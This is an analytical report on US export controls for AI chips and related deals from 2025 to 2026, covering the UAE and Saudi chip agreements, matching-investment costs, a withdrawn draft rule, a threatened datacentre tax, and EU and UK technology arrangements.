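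Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in December 2025 but again did not say how many chips it contained. By September 2026 it was selling cloud services that ran on Nvidia's B300 systems and was also using chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. In October it announced about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). About 6,000 were due from late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027, with the second group subject to final agreements. An unnamed American client would take 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts of computing capacity. At this pace Humain will have far fewer than 600,000 chips by late 2028.

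A lack of money and customers may now limit Humain as much as licences do. Semafor presented Luma AI, a Californian video company, as early evidence of demand for Saudi computing power, but Humain had just led a $900 million investment in Luma. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million for chips and power infrastructure, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

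| Buyer | Promised or planned | Licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | 100,000 a year, in the draft of May 2025 | up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | first batch announced May 2026; number and buyer not given |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 a year between them, in the same draft | Microsoft: 60,400 A100 equivalents, September 2025; eight companies need no licence from July 2026 | Microsoft: 21,500 A100 equivalents under earlier licences |
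| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | up to 600,000 over three years, including sites in the United States | up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, November 2025 | first batch December 2025; number not given |

### What the matching costs

Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* says that matching "effectively doubled the price of the hardware". The article is about a later plan to ask large chip buyers in other countries for similar investment. The UAE does have to find twice as much money, but a buyer who spends a dollar on chips and another on an American datacentre owns the datacentre and can rent out its computing power. The cost of the second dollar is any shortfall between what the datacentre returns and what the best alternative investment of similar risk would have returned.

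G42's licence gives a convenient example. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) valued 35,000 GB300s at roughly $1 billion, or about $28,600 each. A one-for-one match commits another $1 billion to the United States. Suppose the UAE could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere, and the American investment earns 5 per cent for ten years. The loss in today's money is:

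$1 billion × [1 − (1.05 ÷ 1.08)<sup>10</sup>] ≈ $245 million

This adds about a quarter to the price of the chips. The rates are invented, so it is worth seeing what happens when the American return changes:

| Yearly return on the American investment | Cost of the match | Added to the chip price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent, the same as elsewhere | nothing | nothing |
| 5 per cent | $245 million | 25 per cent |
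| 0 per cent: the UAE only gets its money back | $537 million | 54 per cent |
| The UAE loses everything | $1 billion | 100 per cent |

So on a simple one-for-one match the price doubles only if the investment is worthless.

The cost to the UAE falls further if it would have made some of the investment anyway. At the same price, 500,000 chips a year would cost about $14 billion. That is a tenth of the yearly average under the $1.4 trillion pledge, which came two months before the AI agreement. Washington may be counting investment that was already planned, in which case the match costs the UAE little and brings the United States little new money.

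The claim could turn out right in one case, if the UAE matches every chip that enters the country with investment. The first licences included no chips for G42, yet BIS issued them only after the UAE had planned matching investment. If G42 gets a fifth of the chips, the UAE would invest five dollars for each dollar that G42 spends. With a 5 per cent return, the loss would be about $1.2 billion for every $1 billion of G42's own chips, which more than doubles their price. In return, the UAE would have the American companies' datacentres on its soil.

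### Licence-free chips after the Iran war

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Emirati officials had lobbied against the war, but after Iranian drones hit the UAE, it joined the war and carried out dozens of air strikes. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Emirati officials then asked the White House to improve the country's status under the export rules. They pointed to India, which had obtained better terms after becoming a US Major Defense Partner, a designation the UAE has held since 2024.

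BIS granted the request on 10 July 2026, under the same 2018 act that lets it require licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and into A:5, a group of close American partners. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips bound for the UAE, but exempted Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Other Emirati buyers, including other state-owned companies, still need a licence or BIS's approval.

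Saudi Arabia and Israel did not get the same treatment (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS cited the UAE's role in the war, its trade with the United States and its investment there as reasons for the UAE's exemption. The war seems to have mattered a good deal, since the UAE had pledged its $1.4 trillion investment more than a year earlier and had still needed licences. Before the exemption, BIS could withhold the licence for each large shipment until the UAE produced an investment plan. It can no longer do so for the exempt companies.

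The US government will soon have another chance to bargain with G42 and Core42, whose exemption expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it, and the Commerce Secretary will decide in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS did not define "American company", and export control experts had never seen such a clause, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming American might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares, or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. The condition might be a safeguard in case chips reach China, a way to reopen the talks on investment, or the first step towards an American government stake like the one in Intel.

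The Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, but G42 has not publicly committed to this. American ownership would make its "sovereign AI" less attractive to governments that want their data beyond the reach of foreign powers, because American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the company. Abu Dhabi has influential help, because Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

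### The argument over the deals

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the deals in 2025 as a way to keep China out of the Middle East, and said that Biden's limits had pushed Gulf countries towards it. Huawei had been looking for customers in the UAE, offering a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, an older model, and remote access to better ones in China. Some Trump administration officials concluded that Huawei could not yet compete. They were right as far as the numbers went, since a few thousand old chips were no substitute for 500,000 new ones. Sacks's argument is stronger for later years, when Huawei may have more to sell to countries that have not yet settled on a supplier. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "not hedging" between American and Chinese technology. The US government wanted that assurance, but he was also asking it for more chips.

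Supporters can also point to datacentres that Emirati companies are building in the United States. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, and has obtained $550 million in financing from HSBC. The two sites would have a total of 80 megawatts, compared with 200 in the first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus. Other Emirati investments may make up the difference, but outsiders cannot check because there is no published list of what counts towards the match.

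From the start, critics worried mainly that the chips would be diverted to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked for verifiable safeguards before any deal with G42. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that there was no evidence of diversion and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race* (2025). The weight makes smuggling harder, but it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the chips over a network. BIS did not address such remote access with a worldwide rule until November 2026. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to the July exemption, arguing that helping against Iran does not prove the UAE can keep a datacentre secure.

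Enforcement is the harder problem, and the exemption made it worse because BIS can no longer examine each large sale to G42 in advance. Licences for G42 had caused disputes inside the administration, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the exemption leaves no room for that debate. BIS has staff in the UAE and can still pursue violations.

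Winter-Levy, the Carnegie researcher, warned in 2025 that AI companies might feel pressure to follow one another to the Gulf, moving a strategic technology to countries whose interests often differ from America's. The Diffusion Rule would have barred an American company from putting more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in the UAE. The eight exempt companies now face no such limit. The matching requirement addresses Winter-Levy's objection only if it produces American datacentres that nobody would otherwise have built.

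The war put the datacentres in more immediate danger. In March 2026 drones struck two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the damaged zones. The UAE is now revising its plans for the campus, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Khazna, which is constructing the buildings, said in August that it had enclosed the first two, of 100 megawatts each, and would hand over capacity by the end of the year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

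Democrats in Congress also object to the Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it looked like an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. The timing makes it harder for the administration to persuade critics that it judged G42 on security alone, though it does not show that the payment bought the licences.

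Huang left Nvidia in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the deals to survive because they depend on agreements between governments (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Winter-Levy expects Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check more carefully how Gulf customers use the chips. In Congress, Moolenaar and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, are pressing for new chip controls, which supporters hope to add to the annual defence bill.

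## Proposals to bring foreign datacentre money to the United States

The UAE agreed in a bilateral deal to match its chip purchases with investment in the United States. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have let it seek similar investment from very large buyers in any country, including companies in treaty allies. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build datacentres abroad. Such a tax would discourage American companies from investing abroad rather than draw foreign money into American datacentres.

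### The steps in the March 2026 draft

The draft would have required exporters to get US approval to send AI chips anywhere in the world, with stricter conditions for larger orders (Reuters, in The Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*). *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) adds that licensing officers would have reviewed exports case by case, considering agreements between governments and how much computing power each user wanted.

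The table applies the reported conditions to four orders. The prices assume that GB300s cost about $28,600 each, and the power needs assume 14 megawatts per 6,000 chips, as in Humain's latest plan.

| Order | Conditions | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 chips | a licence, or an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software against clustering | $26 million | 2 MW |
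| 50,000 chips | a licence, and assurances from the buyer's government | $1.4 billion | 120 MW |
| 150,000 chips | the same, and possibly visits from US export control officials | $4.3 billion | 350 MW |
| 250,000 chips | investment in US AI datacentres or security guarantees, probably on top of the conditions for smaller orders | $7.1 billion | 580 MW |

A university ordering 900 chips could have avoided a licence if Nvidia or AMD monitored the chips after the sale and the university ran software that prevented them from being linked with others into a larger cluster. These conditions would have dealt with the shell-company weakness in the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, because someone with several shell companies could still have bought the chips but could not have used them together to train a large model. A university that wanted to expand its cluster later would presumably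 have needed a licence.

A company could have bought 50,000 chips only if its government gave formal assurances, as Saudi Arabia had already done to obtain advanced chips. The company would also have needed the Commerce Department's approval before applying for a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*.

A buyer of 150,000 chips might also have had to admit American inspectors, but press accounts disagree about the order size at which inspections would have begun. Reuters reported that they would start in the tier below 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware first reported that they would start above 200,000, but its later article *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* described them as a condition for medium-sized orders too. If the later article is right, a buyer of 50,000 chips would also have faced inspections.

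Only the order for 250,000 chips would have led to a demand for investment. Reuters described the condition as investment or security guarantees, so a close ally could perhaps have offered guarantees instead of money. Tom's Hardware understood the draft to require both. It also reported that the threshold was 200,000 GB300s used by one organisation in one country. Very few buyers would have reached that number, and the licences for G42 and Humain covered only 35,000 chips each.

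For a company ordering 35,000 chips, the draft would have been milder than the deal it supposedly copied. The company would have needed assurances from its government but no investment, whereas the UAE had to produce investment plans before BIS issued even the first licences. The reports do not give a ratio of investment to chips for the top step. If the Commerce Department had asked for a dollar-for-dollar match, a buyer of 250,000 chips would have had to invest $7.1 billion in the United States on top of buying the chips. On the assumptions used earlier for G42, a return of 5 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent elsewhere, this would have cost the buyer about $1.75 billion over ten years.

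### What would have changed for close allies

In March 2026 a Japanese company could place all four of these orders without a licence, as it could have under the Diffusion Rule. The draft would have made these purchases subject to monitoring, promises from the Japanese government, possible inspections and, for the largest order, perhaps a requirement to pay for an American datacentre.

A Polish company willing to accept the draft's conditions might have been able to buy more chips than under the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped Poland's ordinary licensed imports at about 50,000 H100s over three years. The reports on the draft mention no national caps. The company would still have been worse off than in March 2026, when Polish buyers needed no licence.

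Tom's Hardware judged that the draft placed greater burdens on America's longtime allies, and that buyers who gain nothing from loyalty have a reason to look for another supplier. It also acknowledged that companies training new models had no clear alternative to Nvidia. Allies would therefore probably have paid at first, while putting more money into finding alternatives.

### Security or bargaining

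The Commerce Department confirmed on 5 March that it was discussing new rules. In a post on X, it promised not to return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE had advanced American exports, and that officials were discussing how to formalise that approach. Ten months earlier, BIS had criticised the Diffusion Rule for giving dozens of countries second-class status. The draft would have removed that distinction mainly by ending the privileges the rule gave to favoured countries.

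Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the worldwide licence requirement was too broad and raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

A worldwide licence requirement can serve security, as the Biden administration argued for its Diffusion Rule, but that rule exempted most sales to close allies. Without such an exemption, BIS would have had less time for riskier orders because it would also have had to review Japanese and British ones. Still, most of the draft looks like a security rule, because monitoring, anti-clustering software and inspections all concern where chips go and who uses them.

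The investment condition is harder to defend on those grounds, since a datacentre in Texas does not make chips in Osaka any safer. Its supporters could argue that the United States should keep a large share of the world's computing power at home, and that matching would add American capacity whenever a very large cluster was built abroad. The Diffusion Rule's limits on American companies had the same aim. As in the Gulf, however, matching would help only if the investment would not have happened anyway. Khan's criticism therefore seems right about the largest orders and the inclusion of close allies, but less so about the conditions on smaller sales to countries where diversion is a real risk.

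### The withdrawal

The government's regulatory website listed the draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", as under review on 26 February. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March. An American official said that it "was always a draft", according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security.

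The withdrawal mattered most for close allies. BIS could still ask Gulf buyers for investment because they needed licences at the time. It didn't have that leverage over buyers in countries such as Japan or Poland, who didn't need them. Morrison Foerster explains that when BIS issued a new rule in November 2026, it extended the licence requirement to five named countries instead of the whole world.

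On 16 March, three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose "full-stack" AI exports, which combine chips with the infrastructure and software needed to use them. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as one half of a dual policy, with tighter review of chip sales as the other, but the draft that would have tightened the review had already been withdrawn.

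### The threat to tax datacentres abroad

At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, after returning from a summit in China, President Trump said that the United States would not allow companies to build datacentres in other countries. He then said that they could, but would face "a tremendous tax". He also mentioned unspecified "tremendous penalties" and gave one example, a company that wanted to build in Finland.

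Trump did not give a rate or a starting date, or say whether the tax would apply to existing datacentres. He said he had not yet told his own staff. The White House's summary of the press conference repeated his remarks, but none of that day's releases set out a policy, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*. Two days later, the proposal still had no timetable or named legal power, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

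Trump gave an economic reason and a strategic one for the tax. He wanted the jobs and growth from datacentres to stay in the United States, and said that letting chipmaking move abroad had been very destructive. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that he also said of datacentres in other countries that "China will take all of them". An AFP report carried by Gulf News connects this remark with Chinese companies renting American chips in Southeast Asia. But BIS had issued a rule against large rentals of that kind four days earlier, and it applies to datacentres anywhere, so a tax on a Google datacentre in Finland, for example, would add little to it.

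### Whether the President could impose it

Trump cannot create a new federal tax without Congress. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that Congress can delegate some of its powers, but Trump named no law that would authorise this charge. Tariffs would not cover a building in Finland, because they apply to imports. The Supreme Court had also already made tariffs harder to impose in February. An outright ban on building abroad would need its own legal basis.

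Export licensing looks like a more plausible route, though Trump did not mention it. BIS could write a rule requiring a licence for AI chips bound for Finland, as the March draft would have, and then refuse licences for American companies' datacentres there. It could not safely charge for the licences, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration could probably obstruct new datacentres abroad more easily than it could tax them.

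Congress is unlikely to support the tax. The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, which Punto Informatico's *Tassa alle aziende USA che costruiscono data center all'estero* expects will make the tax very difficult to deliver. Datacentres are also unpopular at home. About three-quarters of midterm voters opposed a new one in their community, according to the Associated Press poll in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, and Bragg counts 53 local ballot measures, in 52 of which voters favoured limits. Trump responded that communities should bargain with the companies and take their money. The day before, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. That bill would do more than a tax to make building in the United States easier.

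### A conflict with the export policy

The tax would work against the administration's efforts to spread American AI. Companies need datacentres near their customers to reduce delays and provide reliable service, and some countries require companies to process data locally. An American company that cannot build there may lose the business to a local or Chinese competitor. At the same press conference, Trump said the United States would join a new AI accelerator with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", because "we're keeping it in this country".

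The tax would also penalise the datacentre operators that Washington trusts most. Eight American companies no longer need chip licences in the UAE, and the November rule similarly exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters from its new licence requirements. Trump threatened the tax on 20 November, the day after that rule took effect. If he taxed American-owned datacentres but still let foreign companies buy the chips, he would give an advantage to owners that the United States has less control over.

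### Finland's response

Trump did not name the company that wanted to build in Finland, but it was almost certainly Google. In September 2026 Google announced that it would invest €13 billion there over two years in datacentres and other infrastructure, its largest single investment in Europe. It also agreed to buy up to half the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant from 2030. According to Dagens PS's *Trump kräver att Google stoppar miljardsatsningen i Finland*, Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that Google was going to Finland only because American permits were too hard to get, and that he wanted it to reconsider.

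The Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the next day that he was "not very worried". He thought Trump was speaking to an American audience about the investment climate at home, and saw no possibility that Google would withdraw, since it had signed large contracts (Suopanki 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). He said this two months before the tax threat, when Trump had only expressed displeasure. Finland and other allies seem not to have formally replied to the threat itself, which included neither a demand on their governments nor a measure they could contest.

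Finnish environmental law has since caused Google more trouble than Trump has. Google's Finnish subsidiary felled more than 250,000 trees at Muhos, in northern Finland, before completing the required environmental studies. Work there and at a second site has stopped, Punto Informatico reports. Finnish police expect their investigation into possible environmental offences at Muhos to continue into 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande*. A conviction would bring a fine.

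## The European Union and Britain

When the European Union and Britain negotiated with Washington in 2025, their companies could buy American AI chips without a licence. The Trump administration therefore could not put pressure on them by withholding licences, and instead used tariffs to seek investment, purchases and changes to European regulation. The EU's concessions in its agreement included buying American chips, whereas in the Gulf Washington offered chips in return for concessions.

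### What the EU promised

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, head of the EU's executive, the European Commission, reached the agreement in Turnberry, Scotland, on 27 July 2025. The Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) gave the terms on 21 August. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", presumably including China. Once these requirements are in place, the United States will "endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports.

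In return, the United States committed to charge most European goods a tariff of 15 per cent, or the ordinary rate where that was higher. The 15 per cent includes the ordinary tariff, so a product previously charged 4 per cent would be charged 15 in total, not 19. Washington also intended to keep Section 232 tariffs on European semiconductors within the same 15 per cent total. The EU would remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods, and European companies were expected to invest an additional $600 billion in the United States by 2028. The statement covers investment and chips in separate clauses and does not require Europeans to match chip purchases with investment, which the UAE must do.

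The framework is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, points out in its *Trade Explainer*. Some of its political commitments are much firmer than others.

| Promise | Wording | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent ceiling on most European goods | the US "commits" | the President |
| 15 per cent ceiling on semiconductor tariffs | the US "intends" | the President |
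| No EU tariffs on American industrial goods | the EU "intends" | the European Parliament and member governments, by passing a law |
| $40 billion of AI chips | the EU "intends" | computing centres and companies |
| Security requirements like America's | the EU "plans to work" with the US | the Commission and national governments |
| Easier chip exports to the EU | the US "will endeavour" | BIS |
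| $600 billion of investment | companies "are expected to" invest | private companies |

At the price used earlier for G42's chips, $40 billion would buy about 1.4 million GB300s, forty times as many as G42's first licence allowed. The Commission has no budget for that, so the buyers would have to be public supercomputing centres, private datacentre companies and perhaps American cloud companies with European sites. The statement does not define the EU's "computing centres", so it is unclear whether chips that Microsoft installs in Ireland would count. It sets a deadline for the investment but not for the chips. Such a promise would be very easy to keep. About 96 per cent of the AI chips in use in the EU already come from the United States, according to Libertatea's *La un an de la acordul comercial dintre SUA și UE*, which draws on a Politico assessment that called the target achievable.

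The security clause could matter more. An EU official called it a key term of the agreement, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). The Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, found in *What the US EU 40 Billion Chip Deal Means* that Washington would keep its discretion even after the EU adopted the requirements. American officials could still approve buyers one datacentre at a time, with inspections, regular reports and a duty to keep the chips where they were installed. The EU would also have trouble acting together, because its member states issue their own export licences.

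The American promise to "endeavour" to facilitate sales had very little practical effect in August 2025, because European buyers did not need licences. It would have mattered more if Washington had reintroduced licences, as the Commerce Department proposed in a draft in early 2026, but it would not have exempted anyone from the draft's requirements.

### How much had happened by late 2026

The EU took almost a year to pass its side of the tariff deal. Its legislators stopped work in January 2026, when Trump threatened to annex Greenland, and again in February, after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the deal was meant to limit. In May negotiators agreed on a text after Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars, according to Investor.bg's *Страните от ЕС се договориха за търговското споразумение със САЩ*. The law expires in December 2029, and the Commission may suspend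 it if Washington does not lower its tariffs on European steel and aluminium by the end of 2026. Parliament also wanted a clause cancelling the deal if the United States again threatened EU territory, but member governments kept it out.

The European Parliament approved the law by 440 votes to 151 in June (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*), and the EU removed its tariffs on American goods on 1 July. Only the tariff part of the agreement is binding EU law, while the chip purchases and the investment remain intentions.

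Washington's side of the deal had become less secure by then. The temporary tariff that had replaced the "reciprocal" one was due to expire on 24 July. The administration was preparing new tariffs under Section 301, and its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, assured the Europeans that these would not exceed 15 per cent in total. Politico's reporters still thought the ceiling was at risk, according to *ΗΠΑ* (2026), ot.gr's Greek account of their findings. The ceiling on semiconductor tariffs has a firmer basis because the Court's ruling did not affect Section 232.

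Gijs, Munster and colleagues called the $600 billion unrealistic in *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep* (2026), published just before the agreement's first anniversary. The Commission cannot order private companies to invest. It reached the figure by urgently asking large companies what they were already investing in the United States and what they planned to invest, so it is hard to see how all of the money could be "additional". The Commission is more optimistic and counts €242 billion in pledges so far, a little under half of the total, according to Forbes Croatia's *Četiri stvari koje treba znati godinu dana nakon sporazuma iz Turnberryja*. Those pledges may not all lead to investment.

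Stan (2026), in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*, contrasts the EU's deal with that of Japan, which set up an investment vehicle that it can direct towards chips, while Brussels agreed to a forecast about private companies and a commitment to buy. The word "commitment" overstates the EU's position, since it only "intends" to make the purchase.

### Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The deal is a memorandum of understanding with no legal force. It covers nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common AI standards and the promotion of datacentre and AI model exports, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, announced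 £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, mostly in AI infrastructure.

Washington suspended the deal three months later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director and the official responsible for the deal, said publicly that Britain must first make "substantial progress" in trade talks. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* cites a Financial Times report that American officials were frustrated with British rules for food and industrial goods. Kirkwood also lists Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules among the disputes. The suspension affected cooperation between the two governments, but British companies could still buy chips.

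The two governments cautiously resumed work in February 2026, beginning with civil nuclear power and a joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reported that the AI and quantum parts were making no progress. In late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with no agreement on the tax or on online safety. In June Britain's business secretary, Peter Kyle, had suggested a technology partnership with the EU modelled on the American one (Martuscelli 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

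### The datacentres that came with the deal

Two of the best-known British projects have since lost their main American customer. Stargate UK was to be a British version of OpenAI's American datacentre programme, built with Nvidia and the British company Nscale. OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The companies named only one site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, where existing datacentres have a capacity of about 35 megawatts. If each chip needed as much power as those Humain has ordered, 31,000 would need about 72 megawatts, about twice the site's current capacity. When OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, nobody had applied for planning permission for new datacentres there, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

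OpenAI blamed the pause of its UK Stargate project on high energy costs and British regulation, especially the unsettled question of whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought OpenAI was also reducing its risks before selling shares to the public. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* notes that OpenAI was scaling back other plans at the time, including an expansion of its main site in Texas.

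The project may never have been very solid. The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). People involved told the newspaper that British officials had hurriedly brought Nscale and OpenAI together because they wanted something to announce during Trump's visit. According to ITHome's Chinese summary of the investigation, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential" investment that the government publicised was notional.

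The other project is Nscale's planned £2 billion datacentre in Loughton, north-east of London. Microsoft had agreed to rent computing capacity there but withdrew in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that the site will not get its grid connection until the 2030s, although Nscale says it remains committed.

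The companies gave commercial and regulatory reasons for stopping, and there is no sign that Washington asked them to. Britain could get all the chips it wanted but lacked cheap electricity and grid connections, which no agreement with the United States could supply.

### Digital taxes and rules

American pressure on European digital policy began before the chip negotiations. Britain introduced its digital services tax in 2020. It takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users, and applies only to companies that earn more than £500 million from these services worldwide and more than £25 million from them in Britain. Most of the companies large enough to pay it are American, and Trump threatened tariffs over it in his first term. In February 2025 he ordered officials to investigate foreign taxes and regulations that discriminate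 against American companies, and to respond with tariffs.

The EU has two laws that American officials dislike at least as much. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest online platforms can favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. The joint statement mentions neither law. Under its narrow digital clause, the EU will not charge online services for the network traffic they cause, and neither side will impose customs duties on electronic transmissions.

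Trump linked these disputes to chips most directly. On 25 August 2025, four days after the joint statement, he wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes or regulations would face higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. He did not name a country. He does not seem to have carried out the threat to restrict chips, since buyers in EU countries such as Poland still needed no licence seven months later.

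Trump's later threats were about tariffs. In June 2026 he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country that taxes American technology companies in this way (Ingham 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). After the Supreme Court's ruling, he would probably need a Section 301 investigation to impose one. Days before Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July, British diplomats assured Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August the administration warned that its threat was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood cites a report that Britain would replace the tax with an international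 arrangement once one exists, as British governments have said for years. The tax was still in force in October.

Commentators often claim more than this record supports. The South China Morning Post opinion article *US trade deal leaves EU as the sidekick in Trump’s China policy* argues that the chip clause forces Europe to import American chips and makes it an enforcer of American policy on China. The clause is a statement of intent, so it does not force Europe to do anything. The article's view of the direction of policy has more support, since another clause of the statement provides for the two sides to cooperate on export controls and on reviews of foreign investment. Similarly, HeadTopics' *Trump Threatens UK Tariffs Over Proposed Netflix Tax* concerns a British proposal to make streaming subscribers pay the television licence fee. The State Department has objected to the proposal,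 but the article's tariff threat is a prediction by observers.

### The June 2026 restriction on American models

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted European access to the most capable American AI models, which Europeans had been able to buy freely. The American company Anthropic had released its Fable model to the public on 9 June. It was sharing the closely related Mythos only with selected organisations because the model was good at hacking. They received it through Project Glasswing, which helps them find weaknesses in their own software. By mid-June the administration was blocking allies' access to both models. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to an Axios report carried in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

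Axios describes the measures as export controls and says the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. It also describes a wider "ad hoc licensing regime", in which OpenAI had to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages because of government concerns. The June measures reached further than the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, because European customers of Fable never receive the weights, only answers from Anthropic's servers. They could also take effect much faster than any limit on chips, since a datacentre that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones, while a company can lose access to a model at once.

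The Commission reacted mildly. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and could use an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. EU officials were in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on advanced models, chip supply and cybersecurity. Regnier added one condition, that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said that trusted partners should help to shape such controls instead of having them imposed.

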